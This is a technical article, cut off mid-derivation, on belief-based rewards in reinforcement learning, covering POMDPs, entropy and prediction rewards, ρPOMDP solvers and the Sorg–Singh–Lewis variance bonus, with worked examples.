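# Belief-based reward functions in reinforcement learning

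## Rewards on states and rewards on beliefs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it learns to choose actions that maximize the total reward. Most reward functions depend only on what happens in the world. For example, a robot might earn a point for reaching its charging dock and lose one for falling down the stairs, whatever it believed at the time.

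A belief-based reward depends on the agent's belief, which in this literature means the probability distribution the agent holds over something it does not know, such as where an object is or how a machine responds to its controls. The agent updates this distribution by Bayes' rule as it receives observations. A designer can reward the agent for being certain, for being uncertain, or for a large change in its belief, and these choices lead to quite different behaviour.

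### From a visible state to a belief

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). The next state depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The agent looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards

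$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

In an MDP the agent always sees the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) drops that assumption: the agent sees only an observation o, which occurs with probability O(s′, a, o) after action a has led to state s′. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A single best guess is little use to that robot, since the guess leaves out how unsure it is and so whether it should stop to look for a sign on the wall. It needs the whole distribution b(s). After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

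$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum is the probability of reaching the new state, given the old belief and the action. The factor O gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

A small example will serve for the rest of the section. A treasure lies to the left or to the right of a path, with equal probability, and the agent has a sensor that indicates the correct side 80% of the time. Write b for the probability of "left", so that b starts at 0.5. A reading of "left" moves it to

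$$\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.5}=0.8,$$

and a reading of "right" moves it to 0.2.

The belief holds everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state, so one can treat the belief itself as the state of a new and fully visible MDP, the belief MDP. Its states are probability distributions and its transitions follow from Bayes' rule. Its reward is the old reward averaged over what the state might be:

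$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_{s} b(s)\,r(s,a).$$

So an ordinary reward already becomes a function of belief once the state is hidden. Kaelbling and colleagues note that this looks odd, as if the agent were "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true ones and ρ is the agent's true expected reward. This argument depends on the model's accuracy. A robot with the wrong map can have a high ρ while it is far from the dock.

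### Where linearity stops

For any fixed action, the averaged reward is linear in b. If the agent earns 1 for finding the treasure and 0 otherwise, the averaged reward is b for digging on the left and 1 − b for digging on the right.

The subject of belief-based rewards begins where that stops being true, and there is an easy test for it. Take a proposed reward ρ(b, a), and evaluate it at the beliefs that put all their probability on one state. This gives the only reward on states that could possibly lie behind it. Then check whether averaging that state reward gives back ρ at the beliefs in between. Digging on the left passes. Now try a reward for certainty, which designers usually build from entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

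$$H(b)=-\sum_{s} b(s)\log_2 b(s).$$

Entropy is 1 bit when b is 0.5, about 0.72 bits when b is 0.8 and zero when the agent is certain. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) rewards low entropy by subtracting H(b) from its maximum, log₂|S|, which gives 1 − H(b) in the treasure example. This reward is 1 when the agent is certain of either state. A reward on states that matched it at those two beliefs would have to be 1 in both states, so its average at b = 0.5 would also be 1. The entropy-based reward at b = 0.5 is 0, so no reward on states and these actions can reproduce it.

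Linear rewards fail the test, but agents with such rewards can still seek information. The best-known example is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one (−100) and a prize behind the other (+10). It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. When the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, opening one gives an average reward of −45, so the agent listens. Under the optimal long-run policy, it keeps listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the accuracy of listening drops to 65%, the difference must be five. All the rewards in the problem are on states, and the agent gathers information because it helps it make a better choice later.

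The treasure example shows how that differs from rewarding certainty as such. The table gives averages over all the readings the agent might get.

| Readings before digging | Prize from digging left regardless | Prize from digging on the likelier side | Remaining entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

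An agent committed to digging on the left gains nothing from any number of readings. An agent free to choose its side gains 0.3 from one reading and nothing from a second. If the two readings agree, it digs where it would have dug after the first, and if they conflict, the two sides are equally likely again. The second reading does help if a third can follow. Entropy falls at every row, so the second reading benefits an agent with the reward 1 − H(b), but not an agent that wants the treasure and has to dig immediately afterwards.

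The value of digging on the likelier side is max(b, 1 − b), the higher of two straight lines, which forms a V. In any POMDP with finitely many steps to go, each plan's value is likewise linear in b. The best achievable value is the highest of these lines at each b, so it is convex, which means it is higher near certainty than a straight line through the middle would suggest. *Convex Is Back* (2025) builds a deep reinforcement learning method around this property. With an ordinary reward, the curve comes from choosing the best plan for each belief, whereas a belief-based reward is itself curved, before the agent has any decision to make.

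Many proposals combine the two kinds of reward. *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023), on planning with continuous states and observations, adds an information-theoretic term, weighted by λ, to the expected reward on states. The sum is nonlinear in the belief whenever the information term is nonlinear and λ is not zero.

### What information does to a belief on average

Whether an agent seeks information or avoids it depends on which way the reward curves. The argument takes two steps.

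The first step is that an agent cannot expect its own belief to move in any particular direction. For a hidden quantity that stays put, let b_o be the belief after observation o. Averaging over the observations gives

$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\,b_o(s)=\sum_o \Pr(o)\,\frac{\Pr(o\mid s)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o)}=b(s)\sum_o \Pr(o\mid s)=b(s).$$

The expected posterior equals the prior, which makes the agent's belief a martingale. In the treasure example, b goes to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so the average is still 0.5. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, point out that this expectation depends on the prior. The agent expects no change on average, but someone who knows the treasure is on the left expects the agent's belief in "left" to rise to an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

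(If the action itself changes the state, the average comes out at the belief after the action and before the observation. In the tiger problem opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again, so the belief goes back to even odds whatever the agent had learned.)

The second step is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function f, one that curves upwards like a bowl, the average of f is at least f of the average:

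$$\mathbb{E}[f(b')]\;\ge\; f(\mathbb{E}[b'])=f(b).$$

For a concave function, one that curves downwards, the inequality reverses, and for a linear function the two sides are equal. Entropy and variance are concave in the belief, so information lowers them on average. Negative entropy and the probability of the most likely state are convex, so on average information raises them or leaves them unchanged. The expected reward of a fixed action is linear, so it stays the same on average, as in the column for digging left regardless.

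Uncertainty falls only on average, and a single reading can raise it. Suppose that the agent has had one reading of "left", so that b = 0.8 and the entropy is 0.72 bits. With probability 0.68 the next reading agrees, which takes b to 0.94 and lowers the entropy to 0.32 bits. With probability 0.32 it disagrees, which returns b to 0.5 and raises the entropy to 1 bit. The expected entropy after the reading is 0.54 bits, which is lower than 0.72. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that, under suitable measures, the expected movement in a Bayesian's belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For the first treasure reading, if squared distance measures movement and variance measures uncertainty, the belief moves by 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16.

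By itself, a reward that is convex in the belief encourages the agent to gather information, while a concave one, which is highest when the agent is unsure, encourages it to avoid information. An agent that also has a task may still benefit from information that helps with the task.

The agent computes all of this with its own model. Suppose the treasure sensor is broken and its readings are right only half the time, at random, but the agent assumes they are 80% accurate. One reading still moves b to 0.8 or 0.2, so the entropy falls to 0.72 bits and an agent with the reward 1 − H(b) receives 0.28, although it has learned nothing. If it digs, it expects to find the treasure 80% of the time but finds it only half the time, so with a reward for treasure, someone could notice the shortfall. With the entropy reward there is no such shortfall, because the reward depends on the agent's confidence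 regardless of whether that confidence is accurate.

### Beliefs about the rules

In the treasure example, the agent knew the sensor's accuracy. Often it would have to learn that too, so it would hold a belief about how its environment works as well as one about the environment's hidden state. Suppose it initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely, then tests the sensor on ten treasures whose positions it knows and gets eight correct readings. By Bayes' rule, its belief about the accuracy becomes a Beta(9, 3) distribution with a mean of 0.75, and the standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.12.

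That spread is model uncertainty, and more trials would shrink it further. But even an agent that knew the sensor was exactly 80% accurate would get a wrong reading one time in five, however much data it had. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual terms, epistemic uncertainty for what data can reduce and aleatoric uncertainty for randomness in the environment. A bonus meant to reward learning does not work as intended if it responds to aleatoric uncertainty.

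*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) formally treats unknown rules as another hidden state. The martingale property and Jensen's inequality still apply. In practice, however, beliefs about the rules and beliefs about other hidden states behave differently over time. A hidden state can change, so an agent has to keep checking it, while most of these models assume that the rules stay fixed, so evidence about them accumulates.

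When the agent can see the state but does not know the transition probabilities, the resulting model is the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP). Its states are hyper-states (s, φ), pairs of the environment's state and the agent's belief. In the simplest version φ is a table of counts, with φ(s, a, s′) recording how often action a in state s has led to s′, plus some initial counts for the prior. The agent's probability for s′ is that count divided by the total for s and a, and after the move it adds one to the matching entry. The reward is still r(s, a), in which φ does not appear. The best achievable value satisfies

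$$V^*(s,\varphi)=\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{\varphi(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''}\varphi(s,a,s'')}\,V^*(s',\varphi')\right],$$

where φ′ is the table after the update.

A policy that attains this value is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it earns the highest expected task reward (the reward the designer cares about) under the prior. Because φ′ appears on the right-hand side, the value of an action includes the value of what the agent learns from it. The agent explores exactly as much as it expects will maximize its task reward, and Fellows and colleagues conclude that it therefore faces no dilemma between exploring and exploiting. As Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note, it will still usually earn less than an agent that knew the rules from the start, because it must use some of its actions to learn them.

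The number of hyper-states an agent might reach grows roughly as |S|ᵗ over t steps, so ten states and six steps already give about a million. This growth makes exact solutions computationally feasible only for tiny problems, which is the main reason to use belief-based rewards in learning. An agent that cannot compute the value of information might do nearly as well if its designer rewarded it for seeking information.

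### Three uses of a belief-based reward

Paying for curiosity is one use among three, and each has its own standard of success.

A designer may make knowledge the only objective. Araya-López and colleagues propose the ρPOMDP, a POMDP whose reward can be any function of the belief, for tasks such as surveillance. They argue that designers sometimes separate gathering information from acting on it, because nobody yet knows what will be found or how to react to it. This is their reply to the objection that information is "always a means, not an end", so a properly specified problem would reward whatever the information is for.

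A result by Frankel and Kamenica partly supports both sides of that dispute. They show that every concave measure of uncertainty that is zero at certainty equals the expected loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem. In one of their examples, a forecaster reports a probability for each state and loses points by squared distance from the truth. The best report is the forecaster's actual belief, and the expected loss is then Σ b(s)(1 − b(s)). This loss is curved in the belief, even though the reward depends only on the state and the report. Rewarding low entropy therefore corresponds to some decision problem, even if the designer never wrote one down. As the second treasure reading shows, it need not be the problem the agent will face.

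A belief-based reward can be added to the task reward as a bonus, with success still measured by task reward alone. Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis, for instance, add a bonus that grows with the agent's uncertainty about the environment's rules. With any bonus, the agent may come to prefer the bonus to the task. Suppose the treasure hunter receives 1 for the treasure, which ends the episode, and 1 − H(b) on every step until then. With γ = 0.9, staying nearly certain forever gives a discounted return close to 10, so the agent will find out where the treasure is and never dig it up.

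Finally, a designer may want some state of the world but have only the agent's belief as evidence of whether it has come about. The reward is then often the plain average Σ b(s) r(s, a), which passes the linearity test and so falls outside the narrower sense of "belief-based reward" otherwise used here. This use matters because an agent may be able to tamper with its own observations. If the treasure hunter were rewarded for a reading of "left", it could tape the sensor so that it always read "left". If its reward depends on its belief instead, and its model includes the tape, then "left" is equally likely wherever the treasure lies, so Bayes' rule leaves b at 0.5 and the tape does not increase the reward. If its model leaves out the tape, every reading moves b closer to 1 and increases the reward.

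## Rewarding certainty about a hidden state

A doctor orders tests until one disease looks likely enough to name. A designer can describe this task as an ordinary POMDP by penalizing each test and rewarding a final action that names the right disease. Surveillance is harder to describe this way because it never ends, so there is no final action to reward. Araya-López and colleagues add that an agent can learn something without anything notable happening in the world. Suppose a robot is looking for an object that lies in one of ten rooms, and it has found nothing in nine of them. It now knows which room the object is in, but it would get no reward for this if the designer rewarded only seeing the object. The designer could include the robot's whole history in the state, but the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable.

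Their ρPOMDP avoids this by letting the designer choose a reward ρ(b, a) on beliefs. Besides the entropy reward log₂|S| − H(b), they suggest the distance from the centre of the simplex. The simplex is the set of all possible beliefs: a line segment for two states, a triangle for three. Its corners are the beliefs that are certain of one state, and its centre c gives every state the same probability. The reward is then

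$$\rho_{\text{dist}}(b)=\lVert b-c\rVert_p,$$

where p selects the way of measuring distance.

Both rewards are zero at the centre and highest at the corners, but they can differ in how much they reward the same evidence. For the treasure hunter, with p = 1, the distance reward is 2|b − 0.5|, which rises and falls with the expected prize for digging on the likelier side. A second reading doesn't increase either of these on average, but it does increase the entropy reward. A designer who wants the agent to be "certain" therefore still has to choose between the two rewards.

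### Convex rewards and tangent planes

Most POMDP solvers assume that the best achievable value at each belief is the highest of a set of straight lines, or of planes when there are more than two states. A point-based solver computes the best plane at a sample of beliefs and uses the highest of those planes everywhere else. This is safe because an agent with a slightly different belief could still follow the same plan, and the plane gives the plan's expected reward at that belief. If the reward curves with the belief, it is no longer obvious that planes can approximate the value function.

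Araya-López and colleagues prove that they can if the reward is convex. With n steps to go, the best value satisfies

$$V_n(b)=\max_a\Big[\rho(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,o})\Big],$$

where b^{a,o} is the belief after action a and observation o. Their theorem states that if ρ and the starting function V₀ are convex in b, then every Vₙ is convex too. The awkward part is b^{a,o}, since Bayes' rule divides by a probability that itself depends on b. The proof gets round this by working with the numerators of Bayes' rule, one for each new state. They form a vector w that is linear in b, and its entries add up to Pr(o | a, b). Each term of the sum is then

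$$\kappa(w)=\lVert w\rVert_1\,V_{n-1}\!\left(\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert_1}\right).$$

Dividing a mixture of two such vectors, x and y, by its total gives a weighted average of the beliefs that x and y represent, with each weight proportional to that vector's contribution to the total. Because Vₙ₋₁ is convex, κ at the mixture is at most the same mixture of κ(x) and κ(y), so κ is convex. Sums and maxima of convex functions are also convex, so Vₙ is convex whenever Vₙ₋₁ is, and the theorem follows by induction.

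If ρ consists of finitely many planes, existing solvers need only a small change: they add one reward plane to each combination of future plans. Entropy is a smooth curve, which no finite set of planes matches exactly. Araya-López and colleagues therefore replace it with tangent planes. The tangent at a base point b′ is

$$\omega_{b'}(b)=\rho(b')+(b-b')\cdot\nabla\rho(b').$$

A tangent never rises above a convex function, so the highest tangent at each belief gives an approximation from below.

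The remaining question is how large the error can be. The standard bound applies to Lipschitz functions, which have a maximum slope. Entropy has none, because the slope of x log x goes to minus infinity as x approaches zero, so the curve is almost vertical near any belief that rules a state out. Araya-López and colleagues use the weaker Hölder condition,

$$|\rho(b)-\rho(b')|\le K\lVert b-b'\rVert_1^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1,$$

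which allows an infinite slope at the edge but limits how far the function can move over a short distance. A convex function that satisfies it can be very steep only near the edge. At a distance η inside, the gradient is at most Kη^{α−1}, so the proof uses base points that lie a little way in. If every belief is within δ of some base point, the error of the approximate reward is at most Cδ^α for a constant C. For a solver that is otherwise exact, the error in the long-run value is at most Cδ^α/(1 − γ).

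Entropy satisfies the condition for every α below 1. With α = 0.5, a spacing four times as fine halves the bound. The approximation therefore converges, but the number of base points needed for a given spacing grows exponentially with the number of states, and C grows as well. Araya-López and colleagues reported no experiments and left open how best to choose the base points.

### Paying the agent for a report

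An ordinary reward can reproduce the entropy reward after all if the designer gives the agent another action. Suppose that at every step, besides whatever else it does, the agent reports a probability distribution q over the states, and the designer pays it

$$r(s,q)=\log_2|S|+\log_2 q(s),$$

where s is the true state. This is an ordinary reward on a state and an action. An agent with belief b expects to earn

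$$\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,q)=\log_2|S|-H(b)-D(b\,\Vert\,q),\qquad D(b\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_s b(s)\log_2\frac{b(s)}{q(s)}.$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the report is from the belief. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = b. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by reporting exactly what it believes, and that maximum is log₂|S| − H(b), the entropy reward. Statisticians call a reward that makes honest reporting optimal a proper scoring rule. If the treasure hunter believes "left" with probability 0.8, its expected reward is 0.28 for reporting 0.8, 0.08 for reporting an overconfident 0.95, and 0 for reporting 0.5.

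Each report also gives one tangent plane, because the expected score for a fixed report q is linear in b and tangent to the entropy reward at b = q. If the agent must choose from a finite menu of reports, it picks the one whose plane is highest at its current belief, and its expected score equals the approximation of Araya-López and colleagues. The error at b is D(b‖q), where q is the best report on the menu. The construction also works for other convex rewards. The designer offers one report for each tangent plane, and the score in state s is the height of that plane at the corner where s is certain. The construction fails for a concave reward that is not linear, because the maximum of several linear functions is always convex.

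The report must not affect the world or what the agent observes. Under this condition the choice of report separates from the choice of action:

$$V_n(b)=\max_q\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,q)+\gamma\max_a\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,o}).$$

The agent can then pick the best report for the present step without thinking about the future. If a guard robot announced over a loudspeaker where it thought an intruder was, the intruder would move, and an honest report could reduce the robot's later rewards. The agent also must not see its reward. A treasure hunter that reports 0.8 receives 0.68 if the treasure is on the left and −1.32 if it is on the right, so it could work out where to dig from the reward.

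Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, prove the equivalence for rewards made of finitely many planes. They compare the ρPOMDP with the POMDP with information rewards (POMDP-IR), which one of them, Matthijs Spaan, had earlier proposed with others. In a POMDP-IR, each action combines a normal action with a prediction about the hidden state, and the prediction affects only the reward. They construct each model from the other, with one prediction for each plane, and show that matching policies have the same value at every belief. In their two-state example, tangents to negative entropy at 0.3 and 0.7 give a reward of −0.35 for a correct prediction and −1.21 for a wrong one. These are within 0.01 of the natural logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3, which are the rewards the logarithmic rule would give if it allowed only those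 two reports.

*From Reactive to Active Sensing* (Veiga and Renoux, 2023), a survey of planning methods for gathering information, states that traditional Markov models cannot reward an agent for its knowledge. This is true if the set of actions is fixed. If the agent is also given actions for making reports, a traditional model can reward it for any convex measure of knowledge, either exactly or to any desired accuracy.

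The equivalence also bears on the objection that information is only ever a means to an end. Satsangi and colleagues reply more concretely than Araya-López and colleagues did, saying that the people who use the information are outside the model. When a surveillance robot detects something suspicious, for example, its human users decide how to react. POMDP-IR rewards correct answers to the questions those users will ask, such as where everyone is or how many people are in the room. An entropy reward on the full state rewards certainty about every detail, including details that no user needs. A system could be sure that there are three people in a room, yet its belief could still have high entropy because it did not know where they were standing.

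With 100 normal actions and 50 predictions, the solver has only 150 options to consider rather than 5,000 pairs because, as the formula above shows, it can choose the action and the prediction separately. Choosing the sensors takes more computation, since there are 15,504 ways to switch on 5 cameras out of 20. Satsangi and colleagues add one camera at a time, always the one that raises the value most, which takes 90 evaluations. They prove a bound on the resulting error under certain conditions, chiefly that each extra camera adds less value the more cameras are already on. Entropy rewards meet these conditions at least approximately. On tracking data from a shopping mall, their method nearly matched existing solvers with a fraction of the computation.

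The entropy reward and the reward for reports are equal only in the agent's own expectation. With the broken treasure sensor, the agent trusts a random reading and collects an entropy reward of 0.28. A reward based on the treasure's true location would average −0.32, worse than the zero the agent would get by reporting that it had no idea. So if somebody knows the true state, at least during training, rewarding reports exposes overconfidence that an entropy reward would not.

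### Learning from right and wrong answers

The simplest menu has one report per state and pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent names the likeliest state, so its expected pay is the probability of that state. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, work out how far this is from negative entropy. With n states and natural logarithms, and after a constant shift that does not affect the agent's choices, the gap is

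$$-H(b)-\max_s b(s)+\ln(e+n-1)\;\le\;-1+\ln(e+n-1).$$

For two states, the gap is zero when the more likely state has probability 0.73. It grows to 0.12 when the states are equally likely and to 0.31 when one is certain. The right-or-wrong payment is thus equivalent to a logarithmic rule that allows only 0.73 or 0.27 as the reported probability of a state.

The bound is weak when there are many states. For 2,500 states it is 6.8, while the entropy only ranges from 0 to 7.8. Even a small gap would not guarantee that the two rewards lead to the same choices. In the treasure problem, only the entropy reward gives any credit for the second reading. Satsangi and colleagues show that adding more kinds of report reduces the gap. One of these earns the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong, so it works as an option to abstain, and the agent does best to use it when it is most unsure.

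A right-or-wrong reward is attractive in practice because the agent no longer has to compute a belief. The paper introduces deep anticipatory networks, which consist of two neural networks trained together. One, the predictor, learns to guess the hidden quantity from past actions and observations, using recordings labelled with the right answer. The other, the chooser, selects what to look at next and receives a reward of 1 whenever the predictor is right.

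Satsangi and colleagues first tested this on a person walking through a shopping mall, which they divided into 2,500 cells. At each of 12 steps, the system could look through one of ten cameras. It outperformed a system that chose cameras at random and one rewarded for pointing a camera at the person. They also tried a particle filter, which represents a belief by a sample of possible states, with a learned model of how people move. The filter scored 1.9 per track with 400 particles, less than a third of the networks' score, and only 3.5 with 1,500.

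In another test, the system uncovered an image of a handwritten digit piece by piece and had to name the digit after each of 12 glimpses. It was right more than 10 times out of 12 on average, so one or two glimpses were usually enough. Systems given feedback after every glimpse learned considerably faster than those given it only at the end. All these scores count correct predictions. They are good evidence that a prediction reward leads an agent to look in useful places, but they do not show how closely its choices match those of an agent that minimises entropy.

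### Planning for rewards of any shape

In *active feature acquisition*, an agent decides which facts about a case to pay for before classifying it, as in diagnosis. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (2025) notes that many methods reward each fall in uncertainty along the way, which can make the agent more short-sighted. For example, a camera with a dirty lens may need to find an object in one of four zones. A photograph of a zone correctly shows whether the object is there 80% of the time if the lens is clean and 55% of the time if it is dirty. Cleaning the lens reveals nothing by itself, so a planner that looks only one step ahead has no reason to do it.

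In *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021) use this problem to test planners that look further ahead. They also want to allow rewards that are not convex, for which tangent planes do not work. For example, a designer might want a robot to reveal as little as possible to an adversary, or a health monitor to learn some things about a patient but not others. A museum might want to be at least 80% sure where a visitor is and not care about any further certainty.

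Thomas and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, in which a planner simulates many possible futures from the current belief and mostly explores the branches that look promising. In an ordinary POMDP, each simulation can follow a single possible state, because the rewards of many such states average out to the expected reward. This doesn't work with a curved reward, because a single state looks like complete certainty, whatever the real belief is. They therefore carry a small set of possible states, called particles, through each simulation and weight each particle by how well it explains the observation. Every visit to a branch adds particles to those already stored there, and the planner computes the reward from all of them. They prove that the estimated values converge to within any chosen ε of the best ones if ρ is continuous and bounded. Another version computes exact beliefs and needs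 only a bounded ρ, but it requires a full model of the environment.

The table gives the average discounted reward over 200 runs of 40 actions for three kinds of planner.

| Problem | What earns reward | One step ahead | Three steps ahead | Tree search with particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty camera lens | Learning where the object is | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Grid with a striped region | Learning one's own position | 1.99 | 2.78 | 2.96 |
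| Museum | Being over 80% sure where the visitor is | 6.30 | 6.78 | 6.60 |
| Grid with unreliable moves | Staying unsure of one's own column | −4.57 | −3.95 | −3.04 |

On the lens problem, the one-step planner did worse than random actions, which scored 0.39. Thomas and colleagues had picked most of these problems to be hard for short-sighted planners, though, and they note that looking one step ahead often works very well for gathering information. Tree search was clearly ahead of the three-step planner on both grid problems, and the differences on the other two are within the margin of error. (The museum reward jumps at 80%, so the convergence proof does not cover it.)

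Tree search was also much slower on the lens problem, taking about 65 seconds per run against 0.07 for the three-step planner. But it was faster on a navigation problem with many possible states and observations, where it took 36 seconds and the planner took 723.

Tree search with few particles can fail in a way specific to belief-based rewards. In one test, an agent could receive a reward for knowing its position or a larger reward for being lost, and the search often failed to find the larger one. Entropy is concave, so by Jensen's inequality a small sample of particles has, on average, lower entropy than the belief it comes from. The search therefore overestimated the reward for certainty, underestimated the reward for uncertainty, and kept returning to the branch with the smaller reward.

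More particles reduce this bias but make each reward more expensive to compute. In continuous spaces, common estimates of entropy take time proportional to the square of the number of particles, and a planner that adds particles at every visit has to compute them again and again. Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, update the old result instead. The idea is easiest to see for particles that fall into distinct states. If the weights w of the states add up to W, then

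$$H=\log W-\frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i\log w_i.$$

A new particle changes W and only one term of the sum, so a planner that stores both totals doesn't have to go through the other states again. Benchetrit and colleagues use a similar method for an entropy estimator designed for continuous spaces, and report that computing the reward takes orders of magnitude less computation. They also prove that each branch gets a minimum number of visits, so the estimated beliefs keep improving as long as the planner runs. Many earlier planners fixed the number of particles when they created a branch, and so used as much computation on the beliefs in poor branches as on those in good ones. Others saved time by grouping similar observations, or by computing the reward from a subset of the particles and bounding the error.

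Researchers have also applied the ρPOMDP beyond surveillance. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) uses a reward that adds a weighted expected reward on states to an information term, which suits a robot that must reach a destination as well as know where it is. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) treats the planning objective of active inference, a theory of perception and action that originated in neuroscience, as a ρPOMDP reward on beliefs. *Model Identification Adaptive Control with ρ-POMDP Planning* (2025) applies the model to controllers that must learn about a system while steering it, where the hidden state includes how the system itself works.

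## Rewarding uncertainty about the environment: the variance bonus of Sorg, Singh and Lewis

Bayes-optimal planning over hyper-states is feasible only for tiny problems. A much cheaper method is to average all the possible MDPs under the current belief b and plan in the result, the mean MDP. If θ stands for one possible MDP, its rewards and transition probabilities are

$$R_b(s,a)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R_\theta(s,a),\qquad P_b(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,P_\theta(s'\mid s,a),$$

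with integrals in place of the sums if θ varies continuously. The agent then solves

$$Q_b(s,a)=R_b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_b(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q_b(s',a').$$

The same b appears on both sides of the mean-MDP equation, whereas the right-hand side of the Bayes-optimal equation uses the belief updated after the next observation. A mean-MDP agent updates its belief and replans after every real step, but it always plans as if it will learn nothing more.

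Suppose a machine has two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives either 1 on every pull or 0 on every pull, and the agent assigns probability 0.4 to the first case. In the mean MDP, lever B gives 0.4 on every pull, so the agent pulls A forever and earns a discounted total of 5 when γ = 0.9. A single pull of B would show which case is true. If B gives 1, the agent can keep pulling it and earn 10. If B gives 0, the agent can go back to A and earn 4.5. Trying B first therefore earns 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7 on average, compared with 5 for the mean-MDP agent, which never tries B.

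### A bonus for what the agent does not know

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, keep the cheap planner and change the reward. They add to R_b the bonus

$$\hat R_b(s,a)=\beta_R\,\sigma_{R_b(s,a)}+\beta_P\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma^2_{P_b(s'\mid s,a)}},$$

where β_R and β_P are constants and the variances measure how much the possible MDPs disagree:

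$$\sigma^2_{R_b(s,a)}=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R_\theta(s,a)^2-R_b(s,a)^2,$$

and likewise for each transition probability. In his doctoral thesis, Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, concedes that "standard-deviation-based" would be a more accurate name, since the bonus uses square roots of variances.

For lever B, the expected reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so σ_R is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. Any β_R above roughly 0.2 makes B look better than A. The agent pulls B once, σ_R drops to zero, and the agent then chooses by expected reward alone.

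Suppose we add a lever C that gives a reward of 1 at random on 40% of pulls, and the agent knows this. C's rewards vary a great deal, but its expected reward is 0.4 in every MDP that the agent considers possible. Its σ_R is therefore zero and it gets no bonus, because the bonus measures model uncertainty, not randomness in the environment. The same is true for transitions in the treasure sensor example, where the ten test readings reduce the square-root term from 0.41 to 0.17 and further tests would bring it close to zero.

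Because the agent computes the variances from its whole belief, an observation in one place can change the bonus somewhere else. If the agent knew that ten levers were the same type, pulling one would remove the bonus from all ten.

The variance bonus encourages the agent to learn because the agent plans with a fixed belief and doesn't foresee that visiting an uncertain place will use up the bonus. If it did foresee this, the bonus should encourage it to stay ignorant, because the bonus is concave in the belief and so, by Jensen's inequality, learning cannot raise its expected value.

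### Why a large enough bonus works

The proof relies on optimism. An agent that overestimates an action will try it and discover the error, but one that underestimates an action may never try it, as happened with lever B. Sorg and colleagues therefore look for a bonus that makes the agent's estimates at least as high as the true values.

They start from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any quantity X with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

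$$\Pr(|X-\mu|\ge\eta)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\eta^2}.$$

Here X is the true expected reward of an action, which is random from the agent's point of view, and μ is the value that the mean MDP assigns to it. Setting η to σ_R/√ρ makes the right-hand side equal to ρ, so the true reward lies within that distance of the mean with probability at least 1 − ρ. For transitions, there is one inequality for each next state, and adding up their failure probabilities shows that every transition probability is within

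$$\eta_P=\frac{1}{\sqrt\rho}\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma^2_{P_b(s'\mid s,a)}}$$

of its mean, again with probability at least 1 − ρ.

These errors then have to be converted into errors in value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). If each of the S next-state probabilities is off by at most η_P, the expected value of the next state is off by at most Sη_P/(1 − γ). The bonus covers both sources of error if its two constants are

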